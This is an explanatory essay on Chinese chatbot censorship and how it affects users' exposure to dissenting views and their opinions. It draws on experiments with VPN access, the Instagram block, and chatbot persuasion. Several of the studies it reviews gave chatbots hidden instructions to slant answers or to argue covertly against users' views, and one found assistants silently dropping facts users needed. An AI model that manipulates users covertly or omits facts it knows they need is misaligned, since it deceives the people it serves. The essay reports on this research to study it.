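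Some of this drop may come from the survey itself, which also shows 38 million fewer online shoppers in a year when online retail sales rose by 8.6%. Search engines and chatbots are also becoming harder to distinguish, since Baidu now puts AI summaries in its search results. Still, generative AI gained about 353 million users over the same year, so it is reasonable to think chatbots now answer many questions that people used to type into a search box.

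A user who moves from the search engine Baidu to the chatbot Doubao loses the list of links. Someone who reads three search results can notice that they disagree or that all three come from state media, while a chatbot's single answer usually hides both. The switch matters less than it would in a country with an uncensored search engine, because Baidu's results are already censored.

Few people in China seem to use foreign chatbots instead. A survey cited in China Daily's *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (2025) found that domestic models are the first choice of more than 90% of users. That preference is partly constrained, because using ChatGPT in China requires a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets past the national firewall by connecting through a computer abroad. Older estimates, which may be out of date, put regular buyers of such tools at about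 3% of internet users, and people who actively evade censorship at about 5% of urban residents in 2015.

### When students in Beijing got free access

People don't necessarily read uncensored information when it is available. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with students at two Beijing universities between November 2015 and April 2017. They set aside 331 students who already used tools to evade censorship and divided the other 1,476 at random. About two-thirds received 18 months of free access to a fast VPN that normally cost $25 a month. For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged two-thirds of each group, with or without access, to read foreign news.

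The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that described blocked sites and explained that these sites often covered events differently from Chinese media. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Only 55% of the students who received VPN access without encouragement activated it. The effort of activating it doesn't explain this, since 86% of students who won a free subscription to a video service activated that within a week. Students who used the VPN spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook and almost none on foreign news. Fewer than 5% of them visited foreign news sites regularly.

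The newsletters alone changed little, but the quizzes got students to read more. Even after the encouragement ended, students who had received both access and encouragement spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than those who had received only access. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week. When the free access expired, 23% of the students who had also been encouraged paid to renew it. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what foreign news could tell them. They think fear is less likely to explain why the students had not read it before, because such small payments would hardly have overcome it.

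Reading the news had large effects. By the end, students who had received both treatments:

- answered 0.9 more of seven questions about recent censored events correctly;
- expected lower economic growth in China;
- rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10;
- were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21% of the other students.

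They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. Students who received the encouragement without access hardly differed from those who received neither, so the researchers' apparent approval of foreign news can't explain the results.

The knowledge spread only a little between roommates. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if a roommate read foreign news and knew about it. If views spread at the same rate in the first chatbot example, and each of the 42 users who missed a view had one roommate, about five more people would miss it as a result.

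These students were not typical of China. Most attended an elite university where 22% of those who joined the study already evaded censorship, compared with 3% at the other university. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group.

The low demand for censored news that Chen and Yang found has opposite effects on the exposure calculation. If people rarely look for such news, few will ask a chatbot about it, so *a* is small. But few of those who receive a restricted answer will check it elsewhere, so *n* is close to 100%. If *a* is 2%, *w* is 60% and *n* is 95%, about 11 users in 1,000 miss the view.

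Chatbots may also create opportunities that a VPN didn't. A student had to install software and then choose a newspaper over YouTube to read the *New York Times*, whereas a Doubao user can ask a question in a few seconds in an app that is already open. People who would never look for foreign news might still ask a chatbot about it. Reading such news made the students want more of it, so a chatbot that gave full answers might lead its users to ask more political questions over time. A restricted chatbot would then reduce *a* as well as raise *w*, and a calculation based on today's questions would underestimate the loss.

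### When Instagram disappeared overnight

Censorship can also push people towards the material it is meant to hide. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which had been freely available on the mainland. Judging from posts tagged with a location, 53% of its users there kept posting, which they could do only with a VPN. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. By a rough estimate, 8 to 16 million people got around the firewall to stay on Instagram.

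People who got a VPN after the Instagram block could also reach sites that the government had blocked for years. About six times as many people as usual opened Twitter accounts from mainland China. At first, most of the accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists and athletes, and only 1% of their posts mentioned Hong Kong politics, but within a day or two they were discussing it about as often as existing users. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 crackdown, also jumped. The effect lasted. Among people who discussed Liu Xiaobo's death on Twitter in 2017, about three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the Instagram block.

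These users wanted to keep using Instagram, and the tool they used to reach it also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. They weren't rebelling against censorship, and the block didn't make Instagram itself more popular. A block is most likely to widen access in this way when it is sudden, the lost service has no good substitute, and people don't expect to be punished for evading the block.

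A restricted chatbot meets these conditions poorly. If Qwen refuses a question about Xi Jinping, it will still translate a menu or correct an essay, so the user loses little and has hardly any reason to install a VPN. The virtual companions that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued in July 2026 are a closer parallel to Instagram, because people lost something they used every day and may have been attached to. Some users may have moved to foreign services for nonpolitical reasons and encountered other political views there.

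Demand for sensitive information can also change quickly without a block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic led more people to evade censorship and exposed them to sensitive subjects unrelated to it. In a similar crisis, the share of chatbot users who ask sensitive questions could rise to several times its normal level. Providers would be adding new keywords to their filters in the same weeks, so an annual average could hide the period in which users missed the most.

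### Small obstacles and unnoticed ones

Determined readers have always been able to get through China's firewall. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014), a dissertation by the political scientist Margaret Roberts, explains why it works anyway. The title names three methods of control. Fear is the threat of punishment, friction is the extra time, money or effort needed to reach something, and flooding is the supply of other material to distract people. Friction is enough for most purposes because most people are not very interested in politics and have plenty of other things to read. A slow connection or a small monthly fee will put them off without anyone being arrested.

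A chatbot's refusal adds friction, since the user has to look elsewhere, but it also lets the user know that there is something to look for. In April 2016, some students in Chen and Yang's study noticed that China had blocked *The Economist* after it criticised the country's leaders, and they then spent significantly more time on its site. They already had a VPN, so an ordinary user would probably respond less strongly.

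Reframing is closer to flooding. If it removes the cue to look elsewhere, as Yang and colleagues argue, *n*, the share of users who don't find the view elsewhere, should be higher after a reframed answer than after a refusal. In the first example, 60 users received an incomplete answer. Suppose, again for illustration, that *n* is 50% after a refusal and 90% after a reframed answer.

| Form of the 60 incomplete answers | Users who miss the view |
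|---|---|
| 60 refusals | 30 |
| 30 refusals, 30 reframed answers | 42 |
| 60 reframed answers | 54 |

The chatbot withholds the view equally often in all three cases, but 24 more users miss it when every answer is reframed than when every answer is a refusal. If real users behave similarly, the shift from refusal to reframing that Yang and colleagues found in Alibaba's models would mean fewer users see dissenting views, even if the models withheld them just as often.

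A user may mistake a refusal for a technical fault or for ordinary caution about a dangerous subject. Deflection is even harder to recognise, because a reply that recommends the petitions office seems helpful. Liu and colleagues found deflection more often in Chinese than in English.

Users can sometimes notice slant. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot quietly argued against their views were slightly more likely than others to say that it seemed biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it. When a chatbot argued openly, the increase in perceived bias was about ten times as large. But these participants knew they were in a study, and they heard an argument they disagreed with. People who have never heard a dissenting view are less likely to notice when a chatbot leaves it out.

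In *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025) surveyed 384 people who had experienced online censorship or false information in countries including China, Iran and the United States. Respondents who were more affected by censorship tended to evade it more often to check information, but over 79% of respondents said censorship made checking harder. The survey relied on what respondents were aware of, so it can't show how people respond to restrictions they never notice.

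### What a direct measurement would require

None of this evidence measures exposure to dissenting views among users of a chatbot under a value requirement. Auditors don't observe users, and CNNIC doesn't ask people what answers they received. Two studies did observe people's real behaviour, but Chen and Yang's concerned websites, and the later one by Velez and colleagues concerned an American chatbot.

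To measure *a* and *w*, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations from a service such as Doubao, with each user's conversations linked by an anonymous identifier. They would pick out the questions to which a dissenting view is relevant, including ordinary ones, and compare each answer with that of a similar model without political restrictions. To measure *n*, they would need a survey or browsing records to find out what the same people already knew and what they read afterwards.

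People who receive restricted answers might differ in other ways from those who don't. To deal with this problem, researchers could randomly give volunteers one of two versions of the same open-weight model, one with its political restrictions and one retrained to remove them. After the volunteers had used it freely for several months, researchers could test their knowledge of censored events, as Chen and Yang did. If both groups knew about the same amount, the restrictions would have had little effect on exposure, even if the restricted model often refused to answer.

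Such a study would be difficult and possibly dangerous in China. A provider has no reason to share its records, and the Interim Measures require it to report users who break the law. Offering an unrestricted model to the Chinese public would be illegal. Researchers could ask people to donate their chat histories, but those who had asked the most sensitive questions would be the least likely to agree. They could also recruit Chinese speakers in Singapore or Canada, where the experiment would be safe, but those volunteers can open any website, so the results would be weak evidence about *n* in Chengdu.

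## What experiments with people show about opinions

People who never see a dissenting view might have held the same opinions even if they had seen it. It might not have convinced them, or they might have forgotten it within a week. To test whether chatbots change opinions, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare their opinions afterwards. Most of these experiments were in the United States, where users can easily check an answer elsewhere, so the results apply to China only indirectly.

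### Chatbots told to persuade

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited 5,198 Americans online. Some talked to a version of Claude that tried to convince them that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for this and similar policies by 0.36 points, of which 0.21 remained five weeks later. The teacher's video had almost the same effect (0.35 and 0.20).

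A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements lasted a minute at most and were, if anything, slightly more persuasive. Chatbots can therefore change political opinions, but in these tests they were no more persuasive than a good video.

Chen and colleagues stress that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Their participants had agreed to take part in the conversation, so the experiments measure only how many people a message convinces once it reaches them.

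### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

A chatbot under a value requirement more often gives slanted answers to people seeking information than deliberately tries to persuade them. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to this situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to use chatbots to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Hidden instructions made some of the chatbots liberal and others conservative. Participants mostly used them like a search engine, and 81% of first questions asked what the subject was.

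Opinions moved towards the chatbot's slant, even among people from the opposing party. Democrats and Republicans who talked to the conservative chatbot became less supportive of policies that liberals usually favour than people who talked to a neutral one. In a second task, participants divided a city's money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as safety or fairness. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, and they used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

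*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of emphasis alone. Its three chatbots gave the same facts about American defence spending, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally. Preferences moved in the direction of the framing, but over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring increases kept or hardened their original position.

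This was a small, exploratory experiment, and 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or did not finish properly. If the people who disliked their chatbot were the most likely to leave, the results from the remaining 336 would make the framing look more effective than it was. The resistance still matters for value requirements, because official language may put off people who already disagree with the state.

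### Noticing the slant

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. Their opinions moved about as much as the opinions of those who did not. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and only about 100 people did, so the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect from noticing it.

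Warning people beforehand does seem to help them resist persuasion by a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic policy on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read that the chatbot might be biased against their side. One version of this warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the opposing party. People who suspected political bias were harder to persuade.

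In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst told 403 Americans that they would debate either an American chatbot called DiscoveryAI or a Chinese one called ZhengheAI (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Both were GPT-4o, and both argued against the participant's view. Participants initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions less, but it changed their minds just as much. Labeling a model as Chinese may therefore do little for foreign users unless the label also lists the subjects the model slants.

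### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to measure whether a message reaches people as well as whether they accept it. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in three states, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot that offered much the same features as ChatGPT. After people had had about four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

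- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had the hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, briefly and at most once per conversation.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot made an overt effort to change their mind about basic income.

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income on five-point scales. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

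A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ. Here it was roughly 1.4 points on the five-point scale, so the overt effect was about half a point. If 100 people lined up from least to most supportive and their answers followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about 64th place, while a shift of 0.034 would move them only to 51st.

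| What people experienced | Shift in standard deviations | New place of someone who started in the middle of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 51st |
| The same, only people whom the argument reached (estimate) | 0.068 | 53rd |
| A directed discussion of social media with a slanted chatbot | 0.168 | 57th |
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 64th |

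The researchers also treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The overt conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, and the covert arguments shifted it by 1. That 1 point could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Even on the full set of questions, the covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

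Low exposure explains part of the gap. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and only 60% of the group ever encountered it. Some of those mentions did not argue the intended side. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was about

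0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so the covert arguments were also weaker even when people encountered them. They were shorter too, with about 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one.

The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. These people differed from the rest in what they talked about, so the comparison is only suggestive. There was no sign that repetition made up for the fading. The third of users expected to offer the most openings, judging by their earlier conversations, had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.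 The weekly surveys also showed no gradual build-up.

### When people had to discuss the subject

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is more relevant to value requirements than the main one. In July 2026, before the work on basic income began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present the benefits of social media for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, while the other half received a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

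This resembles asking a Chinese chatbot about Taiwan. The user has already raised the subject, so the chatbot does not have to find a way to bring it up, and it gives a full answer that presents one side.

The answers to individual questions show that the slanted account changed people's beliefs about the evidence but had little effect on their views on policy. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 standard deviations, and agreement that heavy use harms young people fell by 0.18. Support for banning children under 16 from social media hardly changed. A chatbot that gives the official account of 1989 might similarly misinform a user about the killings without making them more supportive of the Party.

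The overall effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine. The mistaken impression of what scientists think lasted longer and was still about 0.1 standard deviations after eight weeks. Velez and colleagues did not register this analysis in advance, and about a third of the participants did not answer the first survey, so the details deserve less confidence than the main result.

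### Leaving facts out

Persuasion experiments usually measure the effect of a chatbot adding an argument. Value requirements often remove something from what a chatbot says, and the usual method of comparing opinions before and after a conversation can completely miss the effect of that removal.

In an example with invented numbers, a full answer about a banned protest would move a reader 0.2 standard deviations towards the protesters' view, and a reframed answer would move the same reader 0.1 standard deviations towards the government's.

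| Answer | Change from before to after | Distance from where a full answer would have left the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.2 towards the protesters | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reframed answer | 0.1 towards the government | 0.3 |

Researchers who surveyed people before and after a chatbot refused to answer would find no change in opinion and might conclude that the refusal was harmless. They would see the loss only by comparing these people with others who got the full answer. A government that wants to keep opinion where it is can therefore do so through refusals, without persuading anyone.

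Omission is also harder to resist than argument, because people can dispute a claim, such as that basic income discourages work, but cannot object to the omission of a fact they have never heard. However, leaving out a fact affects opinions only if the fact would have changed them. Many users might read about an arrested journalist, feel sorry for her and think no differently about the government.

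None of the chatbot experiments above isolates omission. The one-sided chatbot in the social media experiment both left out harms and argued for benefits, so the 0.168 combines the two. To separate them, researchers could compare a full answer with the same answer minus one important fact, adding no argument to either. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether assistants drop facts that a user needs for a decision after storing information about that user's preferences. Depending on the model, they silently left out such facts at rates of 7% to 49%. Setting a list of required points before applying the stored preferences restored much of the content. Auditors could use similar lists to check answers to political questions, but measuring how the omissions affect opinions would still require people to read the answers.

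Refusals also annoy users. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated a chatbot that flatly refused a request far lower than one that complied, and were much less willing to use it again. Explaining the refusal softened this reaction only somewhat. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to give a slanted answer rather than refuse.

### Why effects might be smaller under a value requirement

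Politics seldom comes up. The average effect on all users is the share who get a slanted answer multiplied by the effect on each of them. In the illustration used earlier for exposure, 6% of users asked about a subject and got an incomplete answer. If each of them moved by 0.168 standard deviations, the average across all users would be

0.06 × 0.168 ≈ 0.01 standard deviations

This is less than a third of the covert effect that Velez and colleagues found. China's rules do not require chatbots to steer conversations about the economy towards the Party's achievements, although some Chinese models do bring up official positions unprompted.

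Many users also agree with the official account already, so they have little room to move towards it. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against people's existing views, so nearly everyone had room to change their opinion. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, Republicans who read a conservative account of a conservative policy did not come to favour the policy significantly more than those who used the neutral chatbot. A Chinese user who learned at school that Taiwan is part of China probably won't change their mind when a chatbot repeats it.

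### Why they might be larger

The effect of the slanted social media conversations may have faded partly because the American participants encountered other opinions every day. In China, a user who closes the chatbot finds much the same account in the newspapers, on the main search engine and in other domestic chatbots, so an impression is less likely to fade. Eight weeks is also a short time. Someone who starts using Doubao for homework at 12 could get ten years of consistent answers before leaving university.

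The finding that repetition did not help is only weak evidence against this argument. People in the covert group encountered basic income in two or three conversations on average, too few to test repetition well. A value requirement also slants answers on hundreds of topics in the same direction. Accounts of Tibet, Hong Kong and 1989 that all credit the government with restoring order may reinforce one another in a way that scattered remarks about a single welfare policy cannot.

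Velez and colleagues reason that a company trying to manipulate its users would risk losing them to competitors, but a rule that binds every permitted chatbot removes most of that risk. American federal staff who dislike an agency's chatbot can still use a different one at home, so the American experiments are a better guide to the federal purchasing rule than to China's requirements.

Adding one more slanted source to a system full of them may change opinions very little, so the requirement could look almost harmless if researchers studied chatbots alone. Lifting it for chatbots while everything else stayed censored could have a much larger effect, because chatbots would then be the only easy source of dissenting views. In Chen and Yang's study, students' trust in the central government fell after they began reading foreign news, which suggests that a single uncensored source can substantially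 change the opinions of people who actually use it.

### Trust in domestic chatbots

People are more likely to accept an answer from a source they trust. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both domestic and foreign AI products. DeepSeek had a larger advantage over ChatGPT in emotional trust and perceived competence among respondents who had more trust in the country's institutions.

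The survey was not an experiment, so it cannot show that trust in the state causes trust in the chatbot. Its respondents were mostly young, and all had managed to use a foreign product despite the firewall. If the pattern holds more widely, users who already agreed with an official answer believe it most readily, while the sceptics the state would most like to persuade discount what the chatbot tells them.

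People can choose a domestic chatbot for nonpolitical reasons, such as data protection, and still get its account of history. An office worker in Shanghai, interviewed for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, preferred Doubao partly because she could seek legal protection in China if something happened to her data. If ChatGPT leaked it, she would not know whom to call.

### Learning about censorship, and speaking up

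Experiments in China have tested how people react when they learn about state control, though not in conversations with chatbots. In Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing*, 4,507 people read a story about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In eight of the nine versions, the authorities watched or censored either Xiao Zhang personally or the public in general. All eight made readers feel less happy or secure when they imagined themselves in Xiao Zhang's place. Negative feelings such as anger and helplessness rose significantly only in three versions where the authorities watched Xiao Zhang personally.

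This suggests that Chinese providers' duty to report users who break the law may inhibit people more than censoring answers does.

The stories also made people more critical of digital control when they imagined themselves as Xiao Zhang. When Guo and Kostka asked about the government's actual practices, most effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and answers were 4.9% more positive on average. They see this as a possible sign of moderate self-censorship, but people may also have talked themselves into accepting practices they cannot avoid. Either way, surveys in China probably understate discontent, and an experiment that relied on them might miss some of a chatbot's effect.

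Censorship can reduce a government's credibility when people notice it. In another online experiment in China, people who learned that the state had censored an issue became less willing to turn to the government for help, and they found a news story more believable if they thought it was censored. A chatbot's obvious refusal to answer might therefore make a user more suspicious of the state. By contrast, in an experiment with 2,236 people, invented good news about the economy and air pollution raised support for the government. After a credible correction, support was still at least as high as among people who had never seen the false news. If chatbot answers work the same way, a state gains more when a chatbot reframes an issue than when it refuses to discuss it, even if some users later discover the truth.

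None of this directly measures whether restricted chatbots make people less willing to speak. A user who hears only the official view may conclude that everyone else accepts it, and keep quiet. Chatbots can also encourage people to speak through channels that the state controls. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* cites a 2024 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which government chatbots in China made people more inclined to take part in official online consultation. To test the effect on speech outside those channels, researchers could give volunteers either a restricted or an unrestricted chatbot for some months. They could then ask the volunteers how many of their neighbours they think share their views, and whether they would express those views in front of their neighbours.
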